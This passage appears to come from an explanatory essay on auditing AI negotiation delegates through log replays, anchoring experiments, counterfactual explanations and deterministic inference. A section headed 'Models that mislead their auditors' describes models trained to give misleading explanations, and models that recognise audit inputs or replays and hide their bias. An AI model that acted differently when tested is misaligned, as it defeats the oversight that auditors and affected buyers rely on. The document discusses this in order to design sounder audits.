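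That comparison has several weaknesses. The experimenters didn't assign opening prices at random, so something else about a trial could have raised both the opening and the final price. The agents' prompts sorted the terms into critical, important and flexible but never gave the numerical weights, so two agents with different weights on price could have received the same instruction. Each agent's reservation value was the utility of the worst contract within its permitted ranges, which made nearly any permitted contract better than walking away. Buyers could pay up to $45,000 and sellers could go down to $25,000, so the opening price could influence the result within a $20,000 range. The bicycle delegate had a specific ceiling of $900, and an opening price might have much less effect near such a ceiling.

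### A house sale that settled on $225,000

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues gave their agents price limits for the sale of a house. The seller asked $240,000 but had a private minimum of $225,000, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. The researchers ran 100 negotiations with each of four models, using the same model on both sides, and compared the results with an earlier experiment in which people bargained over the same house.

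To compare how the parties conceded, they fitted each side's offers with this curve:

*y*(*x*) = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

where *y* is the offer at turn *x*. The tanh function runs from −1 to 1, so the offers start near one end of a range and level off near the other. The centre of the range is *d* and half its width is *b*. A bicycle delegate whose offers climbed from about $700 to about $900 would have a *d* of 800 and a *b* of 100. The size of *a* sets how quickly the offers move through the range, and *c*/*a* is the turn at which they move fastest.

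The fast part of the curve lasts about 1.32/|*a*| turns. Shah and colleagues measured rigidity as 1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*), where *T* is the number of turns, so a short burst of concessions gives a value near 1. Human buyers scored 0.64 and GPT-4.1-mini buyers 0.008, meaning the model conceded steadily throughout. But the negotiations averaged only about five or six turns, which is very little data for fitting a four-parameter curve, so the final prices are firmer evidence.

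People settled at a median of $230,000, halfway between the limits. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000, the least the seller would take. The medians for o4-mini and GPT-4.1-nano were $226,300 and $228,500. When the parties could exchange only numbers, no median moved by more than $500.

Shah and colleagues then rewrote the prompts to make one side stronger or weaker. A strong seller had plenty of interest in the house and no need to hurry, for example, while a weak buyer had a growing family and no other house in view. These are the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the agents also received a description of the house:

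| Situation | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, and a strong buyer should pay less than a weak one. GPT-4.1-nano settled at the same price in all four situations, and so did GPT-4o-mini, but at the opposite end of the range. With o4-mini, the weak seller got $8,700 more than the strong one. Only GPT-4.1-mini's prices moved in the expected direction, and only when the buyer's position changed.

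The prompts may offer a simpler explanation for the clustering at $225,000. The buyer prompts that Shah and colleagues printed for these scenarios call $225,000 the buyer's "target price", and the matching seller prompts give it as the seller's minimum, so the buyer's agent may have pursued its target and the seller's agent may have accepted its minimum too readily. A delegate that reliably bargains towards a number in its instructions is following a rule that replays could easily detect, even if a sceptic objects that the number in the prompt still determined the price.

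GPT-4.1-mini's prices also depended on the description of the house. Without it, the model's median price was $225,000 in every situation. The description included the prices of three similar houses, which a sensible negotiator would use, so this isn't purely a framing effect.

### Newer models and controlled openings

The four models in the house sale were small and dated from 2024 and 2025. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine models, including the larger and newer GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. A buyer and a seller bargained over the size of an order and the payment for it, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. Both agents' prompts stated how much delay reduced the value of a deal to each side. A patience of 0.4, for instance, meant that a gain one round later was worth 40 per cent as much.

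These patience figures accounted for 90 per cent of the differences in how the parties split the gains, counting only differences that the experiment's design could explain. So newer models do respond to bargaining power, at least when the prompt gives it as a number that both sides know. Shah and colleagues had described power in a story that only one side read, which may be harder for a model to use. The size of the response varied between models. When models from different providers met, Gemini 3 Pro buyers conceded $7.60 per unit when the seller was more patient and $2.10 when they were more patient themselves. Qwen3-Max buyers conceded between $5.50 and $6.70 in every case.

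The strongest models also obeyed an instruction to reject any contract that would lose them money. In negotiations between copies of the same model, the three flagship models never accepted such a contract, while the weakest group did so in 19.2 per cent of deals. A flagship's acceptance curve should therefore fall sharply at a limit like this one, even if the seller's opening price affects how it bargains over profitable contracts.

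Opening offers were still correlated with final terms. When the buyer opened, the correlation between the first and final payments was 0.86. Part of this came from the buyer's private information, because high-demand buyers both asked for and received larger orders. Liang and Xu calculated the correlation separately for high-demand and low-demand buyers and got 0.69 and 0.63. For the quantity ordered, separating the buyers reduced the correlation from 0.91 to 0.35 and 0.31. Pooling different cases could have similarly inflated the relationship between opening and final prices in the car sale.

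Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, came closer to a test of cause and effect by changing the seller's instructions. They used 161 listings from Craigslist and told some sellers to open above their target price. With all four standard models, buyers then paid significantly more, on average by 26 to 44 per cent of the gap between the two sides' targets. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller opened at $2,750 instead of $2,550 and got $2,450 instead of $2,150.

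Warning the buyer about the tactic reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Two models that reason at length before replying were less affected: QwQ compared with the model it was built from, with or without a warning, and o1 compared with GPT-4o, but only when warned. The buyers had target prices but no maximum, so the experiment can't show whether a high opening would push a buyer past its limit. A seller told to open high may also have bargained harder afterwards.

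*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes a more basic kind of instability. In its simulated camera market, smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini, acting as buyers, sometimes offered a price and then made a lower counteroffer. Such a buyer would be hard to describe with any of the usual concession strategies.

### Moving the opening price

A replay can isolate the effect of the opening price better than these experiments did, because the investigator can keep every later message the same. In the bicycle log, she changes the seller's first ask from $1,000 to $1,400. She leaves the delegate's $700 bid, the seller's $920 ask and the delegate's $780 bid unchanged, then measures the acceptance curve for the seller's final offer.

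Suppose that, with the same instructions from the buyer, the delegate's 50 per cent point is $903 after the $1,000 opening and $925 after the $1,400 opening (both points are invented). With 120 runs for each curve, each point has a standard error of about $2.50. The $22 difference between them has a standard error of about $3.50, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the whole curve moved up by $22, the delegate would accept $910 after the higher opening as often as it accepts $888 after the lower one. That would raise its acceptance rate at $910 from 25 per cent to more than 75 per cent.

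Anchoring is only one possible explanation for this result. A seller who goes from $1,400 to $920 appears to have cut his price by $480 instead of $80, and the delegate may have been reciprocating. A higher opening price might also suggest a better bicycle. To rule out both explanations, the investigator can restore the $1,000 opening and put the number 1400 somewhere irrelevant to the sale, as Ariely and colleagues did with social security numbers. For example, she could change the listing number in the advertisement from 1000 to 1400. If the curve moves again, the number itself is affecting the delegate. If it stays at $903, the delegate was responding to the seller's concession or to what his opening price implied about the bicycle.

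The same method works for wording. The investigator writes ten versions of the seller's last message, such as "$850, final offer" and "I can't go below $850", and measures a curve for each. The versions should be equally firm, and the rules should state that a refusal ends the talks, so that doubts about whether the offer is final don't distort the comparison.

Some variation between the ten midpoints will come from chance. If their standard deviation is $12 and each has a standard error of $2.50, the part due to wording is

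√(12² − 2.5²) ≈ $11.70

so almost all the variation comes from the wording. If the standard deviation were about $2.50, the investigator would have no evidence that wording mattered.

Language can greatly affect the outcome for some models. When Liang and Xu removed messages and let agents exchange only formal offers, the buyer's share of the gains rose from 39.8 to 64.1 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent for GPT-5-mini. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 37.9 to 40.5 per cent, which could have been chance. The same restriction shifted gains towards sellers for Google's flagship, so language can still affect strong models.

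### A rule with more arguments

A defender of measurement can accept the $22 shift and still say that the delegate has a rule. Its threshold depends on the opening price as well as the limit, in the same way that a tit-for-tat bidder's next offer depends on the seller's last one. The simplest version that fits both midpoints is

threshold = $903 + 0.055 × (opening price − $1,000)

The investigator can check this formula's predictions. For example, it predicts a midpoint of $914 after an opening of $1,200. If she runs that case and the midpoint is close to $914, she has learned something about the delegate that the first two curves didn't show. The line can't continue forever, since it would give a threshold of $1,123 for an opening of $5,000, but testing a few more openings would show where it flattens.

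The formula may be a rule, but it is not the one the buyer wanted. She asked for a ceiling of $900, and a seller who knew the formula could raise the price by opening higher. A threshold measured in one negotiation also would not carry over to her next purchase. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes a model of human choice in which a person's preferences are easy to influence until a first decision fixes them. A delegate has no record of its first decision once the log is gone, so the next seller's opening price could set a new threshold.

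This defence stops being useful when each new wording needs its own parameter. An investigator can always fit ten wordings perfectly with ten separate midpoints. To test whether the midpoints follow a pattern, she can look for features that explain the differences, such as an apology or a deadline in the message. She fits a formula to nine wordings, predicts the midpoint for the tenth, and repeats this with each wording left out in turn. If her predictions are typically off by $12, and guessing the average every time would do as well, the formula gives her no basis for predicting an eleventh wording.

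She could still report the average midpoint and how much it varies, so the buyer would know roughly what to expect from a seller whose phrasing nobody can predict. Her results for the exact wording in the log would also remain valid, because a dispute about one sale doesn't require a rule that covers others. But she would have to give up the claim that $903 is the delegate's limit.

The evidence so far suggests that strong models are some way from this extreme. Zhang and colleagues found that agents kept the same bargaining style against different kinds of counterparty. In Liang and Xu's experiments, Qwen buyers took the largest share of the gains from sellers running the same model, followed by Google's and then OpenAI's, and this order stayed the same when the experimenters removed either the messages or the cost of delay. But these patterns are in averages over many negotiations, and a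 model with a stable average could still shift its threshold in a particular sale by $20 depending on the seller's wording.

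## The view that the nearest change is enough: counterfactual explanations in auditing

A buyer who disputes a single sale may only need to know what would have had to be different for the delegate to refuse the seller's $850 offer.

In research on automated decisions about loans and jobs, a *counterfactual explanation* states a small change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, note that "counterfactual" means something different here than in causal inference. The method developed around models that give the same answer to the same application every time, so it usually doesn't account for chance.

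### The smallest change that alters a decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the method for people affected by an algorithm's decision. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because she earns £30,000 a year, and that it would have approved her at £45,000. She can then check whether the lender had her income right, contest the decision, or try to earn more before she applies again, even though she learns nothing about the inside of the lender's model, which may contain millions of numbers.

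To find the explanation, the lender searches for an input *x*′ that is close to the applicant's real input *x* and gets the score *y*′ that she needs. The search minimises

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

where *f* is the lender's model and *d* is a measure of distance. The first term is a penalty for missing the desired score and the second is a penalty for departing from the applicant's real circumstances. The search repeats with larger and larger values of λ until the score is close enough to the target.

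Suppose a lender gives one point for every £1,000 of income and five for every year in the current job, and approves anyone with at least 55 points. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and two years in her job has 40. She could make up the missing 15 points with £15,000 more income or three more years in the job. To compare pounds with years, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between people in the data, and add up the results. If the deviation is £10,000 for income and four years for time in the job, the extra income is a distance of 1.5 and the extra years are a distance of 0.75. The lender would therefore tell her to stay in her job for three more years.

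With λ at 0.01, the search would stop at two and a half years, leaving her 2.5 points short, because the last half-year would add more distance than it saved in penalty. With λ at 1, it would stop within 0.03 points of the pass mark. Adding distances this way also favours explanations that change few things. Getting half the points from each source would mean a larger distance, about 1.1, so the search changes the years alone. If the lender squared the differences before adding them, the nearest solution would change both.

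Wachter and colleagues used data on law students to show how much a counterfactual depends on the distance measure. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score, using data that tends to produce models biased against Black students. One Black student had an earlier grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. Under a plain squared distance, the nearest change that gave her an average prediction made her white and raised her earlier grade average to 5.3, which is impossible on a four-point scale. Under the weighted distance, her grades stayed the same and her exam score rose to 33.5, but her race still changed to white.

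For two white students, the explanations changed only the exam score, although the same model made all the predictions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that an explanation that changes someone's race is evidence that race affected the decision, but an explanation that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race had no effect. Similarly, if the buyer in the bicycle sale learns that her delegate would have refused a higher price, she can't infer that the words "final offer" had no effect on the delegate's decision.

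### Changes that a person could make

The nearest change may be useless to the person who receives it, so Wachter and colleagues suggested giving several. DiCE, a later tool, searches for *k* explanations at once by minimising

(1/*k*) Σ *L*(*f*(*c<sub>i</sub>*), *y*) + (λ<sub>1</sub>/*k*) Σ |*c<sub>i</sub>* − *x*| − λ<sub>2</sub> diversity(*c*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c<sub>k</sub>*)

The first two terms are the averages of the old penalties, and the third is a bonus for explanations that differ from one another. With two explanations, the bonus is 1 − *s*², where *s* is 1/(1 + the distance between them). The bonus is 0 if the explanations are identical and 0.75 if the distance between them is 1.

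Varied suggestions can still be unrealistic. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, ran DiCE for a 33-year-old woman with an associate degree whom a model predicted to earn no more than $50,000. In one explanation, she had a doctorate and a capital gain of $33,703, and worked one hour less a week. In another, she had a white-collar job, a capital gain of $99,985 and a capital loss of $4,333.

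Research on *algorithmic recourse* looks for changes that people can carry out. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes how the criteria for such changes became stricter. Early methods ruled out changes that nobody could make, such as becoming younger. Later methods also accounted for how changing one feature causes others to change. The newest add constraints specific to each person, since a step that is easy for one applicant may be impossible for another.

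*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) uses a loan example to show why causes matter. An applicant who raises her income by changing jobs also resets her length of employment. With the invented scores above, a new job at £45,000 would leave her with 45 points, so the lender would refuse her again despite the extra £15,000. If she stayed in her current job for two more years and got a £5,000 raise, she would reach 55 points, even though both changes are smaller than those in the two single-change explanations.

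Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models, which are hard to build and to explain to a layperson. An applicant who only wants to check her file for mistakes doesn't need one, because a typing error in her income has no effect on her years of employment.

### The nearest changes in the bicycle log

On the invented acceptance curve, the delegate accepts a final offer of about $903 half the time, so a price about $53 above the actual $850 would have made it more likely to refuse than accept. Another explanation involves the buyer's limit. If the delegate stops about $3 above whatever limit it receives, a limit just under $847 would also have made it likely to refuse $850. An investigator would have to confirm this by replaying the last turn with several lower limits. The restored history wouldn't contradict the new limit, because the delegate's earlier bids of $700 and $780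 are below $847.

Both explanations are true of the same sale, but one concerns the price the seller chose and the other the limit the buyer set. If the buyer complains that she paid too much, the explanation about her limit suggests that she should have set a lower one. A third explanation might involve the firm that built the delegate. Perhaps the delegate would have refused $850 if its system prompt had told it to make one more counteroffer before accepting anything.

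The buyer also wanted a lower price, and whether a refusal would have got her one depends on the seller's reply. A loan applicant doesn't have this problem, because the lender whose decision she wants to change can also approve her. The method fits better in the version of the sale where the delegate refused a final offer of $910 and the buyer lost the bicycle. The nearest changes are then a price about $7 lower or a limit about $7 higher, and she can set the higher limit herself next time.

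Chance complicates both versions because a credit model has one boundary, while a delegate that samples its words has a different one for each set of random draws. If a lower price never turns an acceptance into a refusal, about 80 per cent of those boundaries lie between $880 and $922, and the $53 is the distance from the sale price to roughly the middle of that range. The actual sale may have been $30 or $70 from a refusal, and only a noise-fixed replay with saved random states could show which.

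Free text also makes "nearest" hard to define. Wachter and colleagues had to restrict race to 0 or 1 because their search had assigned students fractional and even negative values. They also warned that counterfactuals weren't yet reliable as explanations for inputs such as photographs. In a negotiation log, the smallest edit that makes a delegate refuse might be a missing comma, if the delegate was already close to refusing. That explanation would be true but useless to the buyer, so someone has to decide beforehand which edits count.

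### What each method can establish

The table compares counterfactual explanations with the three kinds of replay in the earlier sections, using the run counts from the bicycle examples.

| | Replayed offers | Scripted counterparties | Noise-fixed replay | Counterfactual explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The price at one turn | The seller's behaviour over several turns | An offer, message or instruction, with the random draws kept | Any input on an agreed list |
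| Who chooses the change | The investigator | The investigator | Often the person with the complaint | A search, using a distance measure that the explainer picks |
| One decision or many turns | One | Many | Most secure for one | One |
| Fixed or random output | Random, averaged over runs | Random, averaged over runs | Fixed | Usually assumes fixed |
| Does another party react? | No, if the offer is final | Yes, by a script | Not within one turn | No |
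| Result | A curve | A pattern of bids | A yes or no, or a probability | One or more points on the boundary |
| Runs needed | 120 for six prices | 40 for two scripts | One per change with saved noise; otherwise a few hundred per price | About 5 per input with fixed output; about 100 with 20 runs per step |
| What it can prove in a dispute | How far the delegate would usually have gone | Whether it concedes by the clock or in reply | Whether the same draws would have led to another answer | That a particular change would have been enough |

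A counterfactual explanation takes very little work to produce when the same input always gives the same output, but most of that advantage disappears when the investigator has to repeat each step to average out chance. The buyer can still read the explanation in one sentence without interpreting a curve, and the explainer doesn't have to claim that the curve would look the same in another sale.

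What counterfactual explanations can show is also limited. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) divides them into five types, some giving necessary reasons for a decision and others sufficient ones. Nearly all existing methods produce the same type, a sufficient reason specific to one input. In the bicycle sale, a higher price would have been enough to make refusal likely, but it wasn't necessary, because a lower limit would have had the same effect.

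### Which assumptions carry over

Barocas and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations rest on assumptions that their advocates seldom defend. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Replayed offers mostly avoid this problem, because a seller can type a different price. The problem remains for replayed instructions, because a buyer who had typed $847 in the instructions would have changed the whole negotiation from the first bid, much as taking a new job changes more than a person's salary.

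Counterfactual explanations also assume that the data can supply a common scale for different features. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data makes a year of employment equivalent to $5,000 of income and another whose data makes it equivalent to twice as much, so the two lenders could give the same applicant different advice. The problem is worse in a negotiation. An investigator can compare $53 on the price with $53 on the limit, but no data shows how many dollars removing the word "final" is worth. She can report the nearest change of each kind separately and leave the comparison to the parties.

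Explanations can also conflict with a person's other aims. Barocas and colleagues mention someone who wants a new job for its health insurance but whose lender advises staying longer in the old one. A bicycle buyer who learns that a limit of $847 would have prevented the purchase might set that limit next time and miss a bicycle at $860 that she would have been glad to buy. The explanation would still be true of the first sale, even though it was poor advice for the next.

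The remaining assumptions concern the model itself. A lender's model may not be *monotonic*, meaning that a change in the recommended direction may not always help. It might classify someone with two to four years in a job as a good risk and someone with five or more as a bad one. A replay can check for this by testing prices on both sides of the supposed boundary. If a delegate refuses $903 but accepts $940, the buyer should know this before anyone tells her the margin was $53.

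A decision often has more than two possible outcomes. Barocas and colleagues describe a careful borrower who wants a loan only at a low interest rate but receives an explanation of how to qualify for an expensive one. An explanation of what would have stopped the delegate from accepting has the same problem, because it doesn't distinguish a refusal that ends the talks from a counteroffer that might have saved the buyer $20.

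Explanations can also go out of date. Lenders retrain their models, so an applicant may spend a year following advice that no longer works. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat an explanation as a promise that the lender would have to honour even after changing the model. Other researchers have looked for *robust* recommendations, which are likely to remain valid after a model update. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, found that this pushes recommendations towards parts of the data that mostly reflect how the majority behaves, which leaves other people with fewer options.

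They propose instead that the firm share responsibility by choosing, when several models predict equally well, the one that keeps its earlier explanations valid. A firm that sells delegates could do something similar by testing each new version on old logs before release. An update matters less in a dispute about a past sale, provided the investigator can still run the version that negotiated.

### Choosing the convenient explanation

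If several explanations are equally near, whoever picks one has some power over the result. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender can choose which features to mention and which interest rate to explain, and may do so with its own profit in mind. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) discusses evidence that people who can choose among several explanations can often find one that leaves out a sensitive feature such as race. Such an explanation is true but makes the decision look better than it was.

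A firm that sold the bicycle delegate would have the same choice. It could truthfully tell the buyer that her own limit was too high. The choice of model gives it more freedom. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who would need £5,000 more income under one model and £15,000 more under another that is equally accurate. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), explanations from one model often fail on another that performs as well. An investigator who replays a log on a similar but different model may therefore get a different nearest change.

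*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that someone who wants a decision overturned may need many explanations. She has to show that the decision rested on something it shouldn't have, and a single explanation can't settle that when others are true at the same time. The number she may need grows exponentially with the number of features that might be improper. If she has to test every combination, three suspect features require seven tests and ten require 1,023.

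The bicycle log has fewer obvious candidate causes: the claim that the offer was final, the seller's friendly tone and his high opening price. An investigator could test all seven combinations of these three with 20 runs each, or 140 in total. Replay lets her choose the tests herself, whereas a loan applicant normally sees only what the lender decides to send. But if only the firm can run the delegate, the buyer is in the same position as the applicant.

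### Models that mislead their auditors

Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest firm could train a model to produce misleading counterfactual explanations. Common methods of searching for a counterfactual, including the one Wachter and colleagues used, take small steps that improve the result and stop when no small step helps, so they can settle on one that is far from the best. Slack and colleagues trained neural networks so that a search from a person's real data would stop at a distant counterfactual, while a search from slightly altered data would find a near one. A firm that knew the alteration could apply it to the data of people it favoured.

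In one test of a model that predicted violent crime in American communities, the average distance to a favourable prediction was 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the others, which would have seemed fair to an auditor. After the hidden alteration, the figure for the others fell to 1.8. The model's accuracy was 80.9 per cent, compared with 81.2 per cent for an unmanipulated model. Across four search methods and two data sets, the alteration reduced the distance by a factor of between 1.8 and 20. In a lending example, the alteration only changed a man's age by half a year.

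The best defence was to add random noise to the starting point of the search, which cut the factor from 20 to 1.2. But the model trained against that defence was only 75.3 per cent accurate. A completely random start left a factor of 4.3. Searching over fewer features and using a smaller model also weakened the attack.

This trick wouldn't work against an investigator who replays prices at $10 steps from $850 to $1,000, because she tests the whole range and can't get stuck. It could matter if she let a program search through rewordings of the seller's message, which can't be laid out in even steps like prices.

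A second kind of deception is more worrying for replays. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an earlier attack in which a biased model includes a detector for auditors. The explanation tools test artificial inputs that don't look like real applications, so the model can recognise them and hide its bias in its answers. A replayed negotiation can also look artificial, especially if it includes a notice about final rounds that real sellers never use. A firm that ran the replays on its own servers could also notice the same conversation arriving 120 times.

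The paper argues that no method relying only on after-the-fact explanations is guaranteed to expose such a model, though audits can still be useful in practice. Replays allow one check that explanations don't, because the log records real behaviour. If the delegate accepted $850 in the sale but refuses it in nearly every unchanged replay, something about the replay differs from the sale. The firm could still make replays at the logged price match the log and replays at other prices misleading, so an investigator would do better to run a sealed copy of the delegate on her own machine.

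### What an explanation gives away

Each counterfactual explanation marks a point close to the boundary between two decisions, which is where an outsider learns most about a model. Aïvodji and colleagues measured this by sending data about people to three models, which predicted income, reoffending and credit default, and training copies on the decisions and explanations they got back. With 250 queries, the copies agreed with the originals about 90 per cent of the time or more. With 1,000, agreement was about 94, 93 and 98 per cent respectively. An ordinary attack on the income model, using 8,059 decisions without explanations, reached only 81 per cent agreement.

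The attackers didn't need to know how the original model was built. Even with random inputs and no knowledge of the population, 1,000 queries to the income model were enough to make a copy that agreed with it about 85 per cent of the time. The copies improved when each query returned several varied explanations. Varied explanations are more useful to applicants, but they also make the model easier to steal, and Barocas and colleagues doubt that firms will offer explanations that expose their intellectual property.

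Later work has moved from close copies to exact ones. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows that explanations guaranteed to be the nearest allow efficient attacks on decision trees and groups of trees. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks, reports that such attacks can recover a model that gives the same answer as the original to every input. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) studies simpler models that add up weighted features. When distance is measured in a straight line, one exact explanation can reveal such a model's entire boundary, because the shortest line from the applicant to the boundary meets it at a right angle.

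A seller wants to know the most the delegate will pay, and he can learn that from a single explanation that puts the boundary at $903. He doesn't need a copy of the language model, which nobody could make from a few explanations of bicycle sales.

The explanation can also mislead him if the delegate's answers vary. If he took $903 as a firm limit and asked $902 next time, the delegate would accept only about 53 per cent of the time. He would gain about $54 on average over the $800 he would have taken, compared with $67.50 if he knew the whole curve. If the delegate had a sharp limit at $903, knowing that single point would be worth nearly as much to him as knowing the curve. An explanation of one sale therefore reveals more about the next when the delegate follows its limit more reliably.

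### A right to know what would have changed the result

European law gives some people a claim to information of this kind. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman, called CK in the judgment, whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her too great a risk. The firm told her little about how it had reached the rating, and what it did tell her suggested her credit was very good.

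The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm actually applied to a person's data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough.

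The Court of Justice of the European Union then came close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. For profiling like that in CK's case, it held that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell her the extent to which a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The judgment lets a national court accept such an explanation, but it doesn't oblige firms to provide one, require the smallest change, or specify how to choose among several. The Court's press release was similarly cautious, calling this kind of information potentially appropriate.

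The judgment concerns credit scoring and doesn't discuss agents that negotiate for people. If the bicycle buyer lived in Vienna, the right would cover her only if a decision based solely on automated processing had legal or similarly significant effects on her. A delegate that commits her to a purchase without asking her may well meet that test, since a sale is a legal commitment. The small sum doesn't obviously exclude her, although the Court wasn't asked whether a refused €10 contract was significant enough.

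The decision is less clearly about her than a credit rating would be, because the delegate acted on her instructions and didn't have to evaluate her as a person. She would also need to identify a *controller*, the party that decides how and why her data is used, and that could be difficult if she had set up the delegate herself. A firm whose delegate had overpaid would have no such claim, because the GDPR protects natural persons.

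Even if the right did apply, the Court's wording would cover only some replays, because it refers to a variation in personal data. The buyer's limit is plausibly personal data, since it concerns what she is willing to spend, but the seller's asking price is a fact about his offer. She might therefore be entitled to learn that a limit of $847 would have changed the result, but not that a price of $903 would have.

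The reasoning applies more easily when the person is on the other side of the negotiation from the delegate. Suppose a phone company's delegate looks at a customer's payment history, infers that she won't leave and refuses her better terms. The company is using her data to predict her behaviour, as Dun & Bradstreet did with CK's. If the refusal affects her significantly and no human takes part in it, she could ask how the answer would have differed with another payment history, and the company could find out by replaying the log with that change.

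The company might object that the replay would reveal its bargaining limits. Under the judgment, a firm that objects on the grounds of trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. A judge could therefore examine the delegate's full acceptance curve and tell the customer only whether a different payment history would have changed the answer.

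## Whether the replayed agent is the agent that negotiated

A judge who relies on a delegate's acceptance curve assumes that the delegate behaves on the test machine as it did in the sale. Replays against scripted sellers, noise-fixed replays and searches for the nearest change depend on the same assumption. The assumption can fail because of rounding inside the server, information missing from the log, or a newer model running under the old name. The firm could also substitute a different model, or the delegate could detect that the negotiation isn't real.

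### Running the log unchanged

The investigator should first replay the log unchanged. In the bicycle sale, the delegate accepted $850, and it accepted again in all 20 unchanged replays. At 95 per cent confidence, 20 matches show only that the failure rate is no higher than about 14 per cent. If each run independently failed to repeat the acceptance with probability *p*, the chance of 20 matches in a row would be (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.14. She would need 59 matching runs to bring the upper bound below 5 per cent, and 299 to bring it below 1 per cent.

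Many agents repeat themselves less reliably than this. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 recorded runs on invented financial cases, such as whether to escalate a suspicious transaction. Depending on the model and the task, tool-using agents reached the same decision in every repeat on 64 to 100 per cent of cases, and called the same tools in the same order on 20 to 100 per cent. Each case had three or eight repeats, and full agreement is less likely with more repeats. An agent that gives its usual answer 90 per cent of the time, and one other answer otherwise, will give the same answer in all three runs 73 per cent of the time, but in all eight runs only 43 per cent of the time.

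Matching decisions can also hide different behaviour. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, an agent set aside a faulty trade record in all three runs but called the tool for alerting a human in only one. Similarly, a bicycle delegate might check a shop's price before accepting $850 in one run and accept it without checking in the next. The software can create false agreement too. When Khatchadourian's program couldn't find a decision in an agent's reply, it filled in a default one. An investigator should check that her program doesn't count unreadable replies as refusals.

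A replay that disagrees with the log doesn't prove that the restoration failed. The delegate refused $910 in the sale, but a perfectly restored copy would still accept it in a quarter of runs. Disputed decisions will often fail to repeat even when the restoration is perfect, because buyers are more likely to complain about an unlucky run than a typical one.

### The same prompt on a busy server

Hosted models still give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, even though the software then always picks the most likely token. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of this variation to changes in the number of other people using the server.

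Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. A server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the batch size affects how the chip groups its additions. The same request in the same batch gives the same result every time, but a user can't control who else is sending requests.

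Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

At temperature 0, a delegate that replied with a single word would accept the bicycle at any price below about $903 and refuse it above that, so rounding could change its answer only very close to $903. Rounding is more likely to affect a delegate that reasons at length before replying, because any near tie between tokens in its reasoning can change the reasoning that follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought, and that changing the batch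 or the number or type of chips can cause this.

The remedy is *batch-invariant* inference, which adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. It was slower, taking 42 seconds for a test that the standard software finished in 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the method that same month. But *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could cut the speed of its whole batch by 56 per cent, and suggests this may be why firms mostly keep such modes for debugging and verification.

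Deterministic inference has since become faster. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, note that standard software chooses among several routines for the same calculation according to the size of the batch. Many of these routines are individually batch-invariant, so their system keeps the fast ones and fixes the choice between them in advance. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes in existing programs. When they changed only the load on a standard server at temperature 0, its answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5 per cent.

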